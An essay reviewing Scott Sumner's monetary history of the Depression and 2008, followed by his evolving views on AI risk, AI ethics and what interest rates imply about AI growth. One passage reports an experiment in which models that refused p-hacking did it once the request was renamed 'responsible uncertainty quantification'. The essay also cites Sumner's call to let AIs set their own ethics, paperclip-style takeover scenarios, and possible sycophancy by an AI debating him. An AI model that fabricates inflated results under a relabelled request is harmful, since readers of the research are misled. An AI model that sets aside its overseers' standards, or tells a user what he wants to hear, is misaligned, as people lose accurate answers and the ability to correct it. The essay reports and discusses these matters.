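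Gene Callahan (2016), in *My review of Sumner*, objected to Sumner's method. On June 4, 1928, the *New York Times* reported that the Fed might restrict credit. Stocks rose slightly the next day and then fell 7 percent over the following week. Sumner thought it unclear whether the news had any effect, because markets should react immediately. Callahan said that this settles the question by theory, and that a historian would look in the letters, memoirs and newsletters of people who traded that week. Callahan is right that a researcher who assumes efficient markets cannot use the results to show that markets are efficient. But Sumner mainly wants to know whether money mattered, which requires only the weaker assumption that markets react quickly to most large policy news.

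Kling also worried that Sumner might be confusing cause and effect. Sumner tracked the economy with wholesale prices, which are largely the prices of materials, and a boom in output could raise those prices rather than result from them. Sumner called this a reasonable complaint. He would have preferred monthly figures for nominal GDP, but none exist for the 1930s. He recalled that wholesale prices and nominal GDP both fell by roughly half between 1929 and 1933, so he thought wholesale prices were a fair substitute.

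Hendrickson raised the most awkward problem: prices rose when Roosevelt devalued the dollar, but fell when people only feared a devaluation and hoarded gold, as in 1931 and late 1937. If expectations of easier money raise spending at once, as Sumner holds, fear of devaluation should have raised it too. In *Josh Hendrickson reviews The Midas Paradox*, Sumner admitted that he had struggled to explain this. He suggested that a 2 percent chance of a 50 percent devaluation gives gold an expected return 1 percent above cash, which is attractive when bonds pay almost nothing. People then buy gold and drive up its value, which lowers prices. But they should also want less currency, which would raise prices, and he did not know how to model the two effects together.

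### Money supply, bank failures and Hoover's wages

In *A Monetary History of the United States* (1963), Friedman and Anna Schwartz blamed the Fed for letting the money supply shrink by about a third as banks failed. Sumner agrees that money was too tight, but he thinks the domestic money supply is a poor guide to policy in a country on the gold standard, where prices depend on the world demand for gold. He disagrees with them most clearly about the Fed's large bond purchases in the spring of 1932. Friedman and Schwartz thought the purchases produced a modest upswing later that year. Sumner argues that gold outflows canceled most of the effect, and that the upswing came when investors stopped hoarding. John Maynard Keynes had taken the episode as a sign that monetary policy stops working when interest rates are very low, but Sumner thinks it shows only that a country on the gold standard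 could not easily expand its money supply alone.

Bernanke argued in 1983 that bank failures did harm beyond reducing the money supply, because they cut off credit to borrowers whom other lenders did not know. Sumner treats bank panics mainly as a reason for people to want more currency, and a reviewer in the *Economic Record* doubted that he would persuade anyone who disagreed. The timing of the Depression's first year supports his view, since industrial production fell 21 percent between June 1929 and July 1930, before the first wave of bank failures in late 1930. The recovery of 1933 is harder to interpret. Sumner stresses that output soared while many banks were still shut, but Roosevelt had also just ended the banking panic. A reader of Sumner's blog who studies devaluation fears in the 1890s said that the restored faith in banks should not be overlooked, and Sumner agreed that it was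 a good point.

Murphy accepts Sumner's favorite chart but explains it differently. In 1931 hourly wages were only 5.6 percent below their 1929 level, although consumer prices had fallen 11.4 percent. In the slump of 1920–21, by contrast, wages fell 13 percent and recovery began within about a year. Murphy attributes the difference to President Hoover, who urged large firms not to cut pay. Hoover's pressure may well have made things worse, but by 1933 consumer prices were almost 25 percent below their 1929 level, so even a pay cut on the scale of 1921 would have left labor much more expensive relative to prices.

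Murphy also asked how the gold standard could be to blame when it had been in place during earlier, milder slumps, and compared blaming it to blaming a plane crash on gravity. Callahan, commenting on *Murphy Review of Sumner* (2016), replied that Sumner had answered this by arguing that the system was breaking down because France and the United States no longer followed its rules.

### The Money Illusion and 2008

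In a second review, for the Independent Institute, Hendrickson noted that only one of the six parts of *The Money Illusion* deals with the Great Recession. The first half teaches monetary economics and covers the Depression. George Selgin, reviewing the book for the Cato Institute, admired its originality but thought that other topics repeatedly obscured the case for NGDP targeting.

Sumner accepts that trouble in housing and banking contributed to the recession. He thinks it lowered the natural rate of interest, the rate at which spending would have kept growing steadily. The Fed began cutting its rate in September 2007, but the natural rate fell faster, so money was becoming tight by the end of that year even though interest rates were falling. Nominal GDP grew at an annual rate of 0.9 percent in the third quarter of 2008 and shrank at an annual rate of 7.6 percent in the fourth, according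 to current estimates. Over the worst twelve months it fell more than 3 percent, leaving it about 8 percent below where 5 percent growth would have taken it.

Sumner's market evidence comes largely from inflation-protected government bonds. After Lehman failed, their prices implied low inflation. Their yields, a measure of real interest rates, were higher in January 2009 than a year before, though aggressive easing by the Fed would normally have lowered them. Some of this reflected panic, because investors who needed cash sold hard-to-trade assets, including these bonds, but Sumner would say that a rush for cash is itself a reason to ease.

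Sumner thinks that in the Great Depression and again in the Great Recession, officials and economists mistook bank failures for the cause of the slump and low interest rates for a remedy, when both were largely symptoms of falling spending.

### What the Fed could have known

The most direct reply came from Donald Kohn, who was vice chair of the Fed in 2008 and reviewed the book in *Business Economics* in August 2022. Sumner quotes his argument at length in *Donald Kohn on The Money Illusion*. Kohn argued that nothing in July or August 2008 suggested that spending was about to collapse. At the end of July, the Fed's staff expected nominal GDP to grow at a 4.3 percent rate in the third quarter and 3.9 percent over the following year, and private forecasters expected nearly the same. The first official figure for the third quarter was 3.8 percent, and the 0.9 percent figure on which Sumner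 relies came much later.

Sumner said he would make roughly this defense himself, but he gave three answers to it. Unemployment in August was already 1.7 percentage points above its low, and even half that rise had always meant a recession. After Lehman failed, markets clearly showed that money was too tight. Above all, a commitment to a level target would have kept the slump smaller from the start.

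A former adviser to the governor of New Zealand's central bank sympathized with much of this in his review of the book on the blog Croaking Cassandra (2021). He called the Fed's decision not to cut rates just after Lehman failed almost incomprehensible. But the Fed cut rates soon afterward and had them at its floor by December, so he did not see how that delay, or the other errors Sumner names, could have been large enough to cause the recession. He also noticed that Sumner seems at first to claim that the Fed could have prevented the recession and later says only that the Fed might have made it milder.

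Kohn and the former adviser make a strong case that the Fed could not have avoided the recession through better week-to-week decisions. Their case does not refute Sumner's third answer, because a standing commitment does not require officials to foresee a collapse. But no central bank had made such a commitment, so there is no direct evidence of how much milder the slump would have been with one.

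Sumner treats Australia as the closest thing to a test. Its nominal GDP grew about as fast on average from 2006 to 2013 as in the decade before, and it had only minor problems and never cut interest rates to zero. The former adviser replied that the average hides a slightly larger drop in growth than America's, and that unemployment rose 2 percentage points, interest rates fell by a total of 4.25 points and the government provided a huge fiscal stimulus. The quick return to trend is what Sumner would hope for, but it can't show that monetary policy was responsible because so much else was happening.

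### Housing debt and the limits of the 1933 example

Most accounts of 2008 start with mortgages. In *House of Debt* (2014), the economists Atif Mian and Amir Sufi found that Americans cut their spending most where households had borrowed heavily and house prices had collapsed. This is good evidence that debt mattered, but weaker evidence against Sumner, because the Fed sets one policy for the whole country and comparing places cannot show how much the country would have spent if that policy had been easier.

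Kenneth Rogoff (2022), a Harvard economist who has written a history of financial crises, reviewed the book in the *Times Literary Supplement*. He would have liked the United States to write down more subprime loans, but he agreed that money was arguably too tight, and at the time he favored inflation of 4 to 6 percent for a few years. He doubted that the Fed could have produced it, because Roosevelt raised prices by cutting the dollar's link to gold and a modern central bank has no such link to cut. Hendrickson had made a related point about *The Midas Paradox*. Once Roosevelt raised the price of gold, trade with other countries would eventually have raised American prices whatever the Fed said, whereas a promise of future inflation depends on the central bank keeping its word. Sumner agreed that this commitment made the 1933 devaluation so effective.

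That weakens 1933 as a model for 2009, when the Fed's rate was near zero. It matters less for the period Sumner criticizes most, since the rate was still 2 percent when Lehman failed. In *Rogoff on The Money Illusion*, Sumner wrote that his biggest remaining challenge was to convince economists that monetary policy works at zero rates, and that his next project would address it.

### Whether falling NGDP is a cause

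Nominal GDP is output multiplied by prices, so when prices are steady, a fall in output lowers nominal GDP by the same percentage. Something close to this happened in the Great Recession. Selgin notes that nominal GDP shrank by almost 4 percent and real GDP by almost as much. Saying that the fall in nominal GDP caused the fall in real GDP is therefore close to circular.

Sumner argues that a central bank can control nominal GDP, so a fall in it reflects a choice or a failure by the bank. A former New Zealand adviser thought this ignored the difficulty that the bank has to know what is coming before it can act. The objection is weaker for 1933, when the government deliberately changed the price of gold and prices and output then moved together. Sumner prefers to describe that episode as a monetary shock that raised prices first and then, as real wages fell, output.

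Sumner also makes an exception for the 2020 recession. Spending and output fell together again when governments closed much of the economy that March, but he did not hold central banks responsible. He could not have identified the kind of slump from NGDP figures alone and had to know what else had happened. For 2008, beyond those figures, he has only the market prices after Lehman's failure and a judgment about what a different Fed could have done.

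## How AI entered his writing

Sumner wrote about the dangers of AI in March 2017, more than five years before ChatGPT appeared. Vox had asked 17 experts how much people should fear the technology. Bryan Caplan, Sumner's fellow blogger on EconLog, answered that AI serves its creators the way domesticated animals do, so it is no scarier than the people behind it. He thought AI in North Korean hands would be frightening the way a North Korean missile is, but he dismissed stories of machines turning on mankind as paranoid.

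Sumner replied on Econlib that some of the people using AI would be extremely bad. Governments control missiles, and the threat of retaliation can deter even a very bad government. But Sumner imagined a successor to the Unabomber, the American terrorist who thought the Industrial Revolution was a mistake. If such a person wanted to save the animal kingdom by getting rid of humanity, and was willing to die for it, no threat would stop him. Sumner asked whether the plan was to let only governments use AI, and pointed out that the United States does badly at keeping drugs out. His argument works only if one person could someday do enormous harm with AI before anyone else could stop it. He argued only that nobody had ruled this out, not that it was likely.

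His other argument drew on economists' disagreement about the minimum wage. Sumner knows the field well enough to conclude that economists don't know who is right. Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Bill Gates and the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought AI might threaten human existence, while other very clever people did not. If that disagreement also came from ignorance, he was "very worried." He also distrusted assurances that something could never happen. A professor of biotechnology had once told him that human cloning was impossible because people are too complex, and within two years scientists had cloned a sheep.

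A reader objected that none of the four worriers had worked extensively on AI, and compared them to the computer experts who predicted disaster from the Y2K bug without knowing the code involved. Sumner replied that he would expect people who work on AI to be unworried even if it had hidden dangers. That is a fair point about self-interest, but it means optimists inside the field could not change his mind. Disagreement among experts is a good reason to take a danger seriously, though it is little evidence of how large the danger is. Sumner said he was not competent to judge what anyone should do about the danger, and wrote in the comments that biotech research worried him more.

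### Among the forecasters in 2024

By June 2024 Sumner had met many of the people making the forecasts. He spent a few days at LessOnline, a meetup of about 400 people in the San Francisco Bay Area that draws writers and readers of blogs about rationality and AI. His post about the trip on his blog, The Money Illusion, is titled *Melancholia*, after a Lars von Trier film in which a few experts know that the world is about to end.

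In conversations about AI, one man half-jokingly offered to draw up a contract to have Sumner's body frozen, saying that AI was advancing so fast that he would not have to stay dead for long. A younger man was struggling to choose a field of study because he could not think of a white-collar job that was safe from AI. Sumner agreed that an accountant would be much easier to replace than a plumber. After many such conversations, the public's fear that machines would take every job began to sound to him like good news, because in that future humanity would have survived.

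In the comments he called himself agnostic, but he found most of the skeptics' arguments "really weak." He gave little weight to the failure of earlier predictions, because electric power had hardly changed how people lived ten years after its invention but had transformed their lives after a hundred. He suspected that the AI people would eventually be right, though he could not guess how long it would take. One reader replied that the AI people had simply had a long time to refine their case, and recalled that most scientists once thought Julian Simon's argument against the "population bomb" was weak, though he turned out to be right.

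Sumner was especially impressed by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who had just published a long essay arguing that only a few hundred people understood what was coming. Aschenbrenner's discovery that no competent team was in charge reminded Sumner of his own disillusionment with central banks in 2008. But when readers began discussing superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field, he called such speculation silly and wrote that no human is anywhere near smart enough to have an intelligent opinion on what one would be like.

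### Whether intelligence makes agents more ethical

A year later, Sumner had an opinion on AI. At the 2025 LessOnline, he discussed the subject with Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Sumner also recorded a 76-minute debate with Liron Shapira, which Doom Debates released on June 18 as *Will AI Have a Moral Compass?* (2025). Shapira described Sumner's estimate of the chance of catastrophe as "pretty low."

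Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, responded to the first conversation in *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?* (2025) and to the second in a post that July. By McCluskey's account, Sumner thinks agents tend to become more ethical as they become more intelligent, and is cautiously optimistic that this will continue when AIs surpass humans. McCluskey split the idea into two claims. He saw a more than 90 percent chance that the world will belong to beings who cooperate and whose ethics are at least as advanced as ours. He was much less sure that those beings will cooperate with us.

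People have extended moral concern to more and more groups over time, which seems to support Sumner. But McCluskey pointed out in *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?* that we judge that record by our current standards, so it would look like progress even if we had only been following fashion. He suggested looking at how humans treat chickens. Most people know the ethical case against factory farming, yet cost seems to influence what they do more than insight does. He thought greater wealth had made people slightly kinder to animals but greater intelligence had not. An AI could likewise understand that people matter to themselves and still decide that keeping them takes too many resources.

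More unusually, Sumner thinks an unaligned AI would probably have better ethics than an aligned one, meaning one whose goals and conduct match what its makers, or people in general, want. He argues that if Nazis had built an AI and aligned it with their values, it would have shared their hatred of Jews, whereas one that escaped their control might have felt some sympathy for Jews. He thinks our own culture is probably making moral mistakes too, and that a wiser AI might correct them.

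This sounds like moral realism, the view that moral facts exist independently of what anyone thinks, so that a clever enough mind would discover them. McCluskey realized that Sumner was following Richard Rorty, an American philosopher who rejected that view. Rorty thought moral beliefs could be true only in a weaker sense that depends on a society and its history. He thought people had become less cruel mainly by learning to see strangers as fellow sufferers, and that novels had taught them this more than moral theory had. An AI trained on human writing might learn this too. But if morality is a product of human history, nothing guarantees that a mind with a different history will arrive at it.

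Many people who fear AI would object by citing the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent of any intelligence can pursue almost any goal. In their standard example, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips kills people to use their atoms, without hating them. Caplan (2016), an economist whom Sumner had criticized for being too relaxed about AI, found the thesis heavy with jargon but agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice," a point Sumner later disputed.

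Sumner's answer rests on empathy. McCluskey took it to imply that psychopaths cannot empathize because their cognition lacks something, and that a mind without this defect would care about others. In his second reply on Bayesian Investor, he countered that psychopaths can empathize but usually don't unless it serves their goals, citing a Perplexity AI search summary. That is thin evidence, but it identifies the weak point in Sumner's answer. If an agent can understand someone's suffering in detail and remain unmoved, greater intelligence will improve its understanding without making it care.

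A better argument for Sumner's view is that nobody can write out a goal as complicated as human happiness in computer code, so an AI has to learn it, and learning what to aim for may involve reasoning about what is worth aiming for. But Sumner seems to use "unaligned" to mean an AI that thinks about ethics for itself, while his opponents mean one whose training has left it with a goal that nobody chose. His Nazi example is relevant mainly to the first kind of AI.

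McCluskey thought Sumner was mainly arguing against people who are nearly certain of disaster, and that uncertainty about the moral trend should bring a sensible person's estimate of the risk below 90 percent. He wrote that bringing it below 50 percent requires examining what goals AIs are likely to be trained to follow.

### Alignment and the arts

Sumner was bolder in *Ever more links (5/20/26)* (Sumner, 2026), where he offered "more evidence that ASI will be nice." The evidence was a Twitter thread reporting that smart people give more to charity, commit less crime and cheat less in games. He conceded that a superintelligence would not be a person but thought AI was becoming more like one. However, the evidence compares humans with other humans, nearly all of whom have much the same emotions and depend on one another, so it can't show how intelligence affects a mind without those emotions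 or that dependence.

The same post described an experiment by the political scientist Andy Hall on p-hacking, the practice of trying different analyses of the same data until one gives a statistically significant result. Hall and his colleagues gave AI agents real data from studies that had found no effect and pressed them to produce one. Claude and GPT-5 both refused, and Claude called the request a form of scientific fraud. When the researchers instead asked for an upper bound on plausible estimates and called this "responsible uncertainty quantification," both models searched through hundreds of analyses and picked the one with the largest estimate, in some cases tripling the size of the effect.

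Sumner concluded that AIs are far more ethical than human scientists and worried that trying to align them might make them less so. "Please let the AIs choose their own ethical standards," he wrote. But Anthropic and OpenAI had already trained these models to refuse some requests, so the refusals may well result from alignment. The models also stopped refusing when the researchers described the same misconduct in more respectable terms, which suggests that their standards needed strengthening. Tyler Cowen, whom Sumner quoted in July, compares today's AIs to friendly pets and worries more about "Wall Street AIs," because nobody really teaches them to cooperate with people.

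Sumner had also speculated that AIs could produce great art only if they were conscious. AI novels that read like the work of a committee would be no evidence to him of an inner life. If an AI wrote about subjective experience as richly and strangely as Karl Ove Knausgaard does in *My Struggle*, he would accept that it was conscious and deserved something like human rights. This test requires readers to tell real strangeness from a good imitation, and AIs learn to write by imitating conscious people.

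By July his optimism about AI ethics had weakened. In *July 2026 links*, Sumner (2026) doubted that philosophers and theologians could make AIs more ethical. He believes that humans became more ethical through the narrative arts, and that AIs can only become ethical the same way. This might not work, because AIs lack the emotional context that lets people absorb what great novels teach, but he called it "probably our only hope." His view is close to Rorty's and hard to reconcile with the prediction that a superintelligence will be nice, because if moral learning requires feeling, making an AI more intelligent may do nothing for its ethics.

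### What interest rates imply about growth

When he wrote about growth, Sumner could return to economics and his trust in market forecasts. In his May 10 post on Basil Halperin, he summarized an argument Halperin had developed with Trevor Chow and Zachary Mazlish. They argued that if investors expected AI to bring explosive growth, real interest rates (interest rates minus inflation) would be much higher than they are.

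Halperin explained the reasoning to David Beckworth in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded on March 31. People who expect to be much richer next year have less reason to save this year. When people save less, borrowers have to pay more for loans. Companies that want to build data centers also compete for those savings. In the simplest model, the real interest rate equals people's impatience plus a multiple of expected growth. If impatience adds 1 percentage point and the multiple is one, expected growth of 2 percent implies a real rate of 3 percent, and expected growth of 30 percent implies a real rate of 31 percent.

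Halperin has growth of roughly 30 percent in mind when he talks about transformative AI. On the day of the interview, the 30-year real rate was 2.75 percent, the highest in at least 20 years but within its historical range. The argument also covers extinction, since people who expect to die soon have little reason to save unless they want to leave money to someone. Share prices are harder to interpret because growth might raise them while a risk of extinction would lower them.

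Halperin cautioned that growth of 5 percent would be astounding but hard to detect in interest rates. He thinks explosive growth is quite possible in the long run if AI comes close to replacing all human labor, and that markets are betting only against it happening within the next decade or two. Sumner added briefly that some economists expect an AI boom to lower interest rates, but that he found their assumptions about income distribution implausible. Rates could fall if most of the gains went to a few very rich people who saved nearly all of them. In a speech quoted in Brookings' *Hutchins Roundup*, the Fed's vice chair, Philip Jefferson, said AI would probably raise real rates but that inequality could push them down.

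Sumner also said he had once believed that AI might solve the public debt problem, and he quoted Halperin's case against this. Suppose a government's debt and its country's GDP are both 100, the interest rate is 3 percent and growth is 2 percent. If the government neither borrows more nor pays anything off, after a year it owes 103 against a GDP of 102, or 101 percent of GDP. If AI raises both the interest rate and growth by 8 points, the government owes 111 against a GDP of 110, which is still about 101 percent because the gap between the two rates is still 1 point. Halperin's estimates suggest that interest rates and growth do rise about one for one.

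The government would gain for a while, because it would keep paying the old rates until its existing bonds came due, about six years on average for the United States. It could gain for longer if tax revenue rose with the economy while spending on pensions and health care did not. AI might still help the budget in this second way, because Halperin's argument covers only the burden of the debt itself.

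### How much bond prices can show

Interest rates respond weakly to outcomes that investors consider unlikely. Suppose a bond makes a single payment in 30 years, and explosive growth would make everyone so rich that the payment hardly mattered to them. A 10 percent chance of such growth would lower the bond's price today by about 10 percent. Over 30 years, that adds only about a third of a percentage point to the annual interest rate, which would be easy to miss. A 50 percent chance would add more than 2 points. Moderate rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't confidently expect explosive growth, but many investors could still think it has a small chance.

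Halperin raised other difficulties himself in the Future of Life Institute's *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)*. Correcting a mistaken long-term price can tie up money for years, which is why election betting markets often give hopeless candidates surprisingly good odds four years ahead. News about AI has also taken time to reach Wall Street. Aschenbrenner, whose debates with Halperin inspired the original paper, now runs a hedge fund and expects rates to rise as bond traders catch on. The fund had reportedly earned 47 percent, which shows that some prices had been too low, but not that bond prices were.

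Rates also move for reasons unrelated to AI. They climbed 2 to 3 points from their pandemic lows, and Halperin thinks this was mainly because central banks were fighting inflation. Other forces can also hide AI's effects. Horwich (2026), in *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, an article for the Minneapolis Fed, found that spending on data centers was pushing rates up while weak housing investment offset it. Matthew Klein, who writes The Overshoot newsletter, notes that real rates rose during the productivity boom of the 1990s. But Jefferson calls the historical link between productivity growth and real rates noisy, so a change of a point or two is hard to interpret.

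In his July post, Sumner predicted that real GDP growth would never reach double digits, a stronger claim than the bond market can support. He thinks people overestimate technology's effect on growth and jobs because they underestimate how big the world is. Productivity can rise very fast in software while vast parts of the economy barely change. If a tenth of the economy grew 50 percent in a year and the rest grew 2 percent, total growth would be 6.8 percent. This is a good reason to expect a slow start, but it fails if AI and robots eventually take over the work in the slow-growing sectors too, the case in which Halperin considers explosive growth possible.

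Sumner sounded calmer about jobs than he had after his 2024 trip. Pioneers who set up farms in the 1890s could not have imagined their great-grandchildren working as pet psychologists or wedding planners, and he expects the next 50 years to bring a vast number of jobs that nobody can picture now. He also quoted a study that found little sign of AI in recent American productivity figures. Output per hour had grown about 2.5 percent a year since the end of 2022, a percentage point faster than before the pandemic, but the study attributed much of the increase to firms working their existing staff and equipment harder. Sumner's own example was hotels, many of which stopped cleaning rooms every day around the time of Covid, which raised their measured productivity.

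He has also begun debating monetary policy with an AI, Anthropic's Claude Fable. He ended one post by asking it for the best argument against his view that tight money caused the 2008 recession, which he admits very few economists share. Vaidas Urba, who had already sent him a response from Fable, passed the question on, and Sumner printed the answer. Fable argued that the Fed's visible mistakes reduced nominal GDP by only a point or two, far less than the whole shortfall, and repeated the old doubt about whether anyone would have believed a promise to catch up. It then countered this case by arguing that investors had believed every sign of tight money that autumn, so the Fed clearly could move expectations and had moved them the wrong way. That is close to what Sumner has argued since 2009, and one letter can't show whether Fable reached this conclusion on the merits or was drifting toward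 the views of the man it was addressing.
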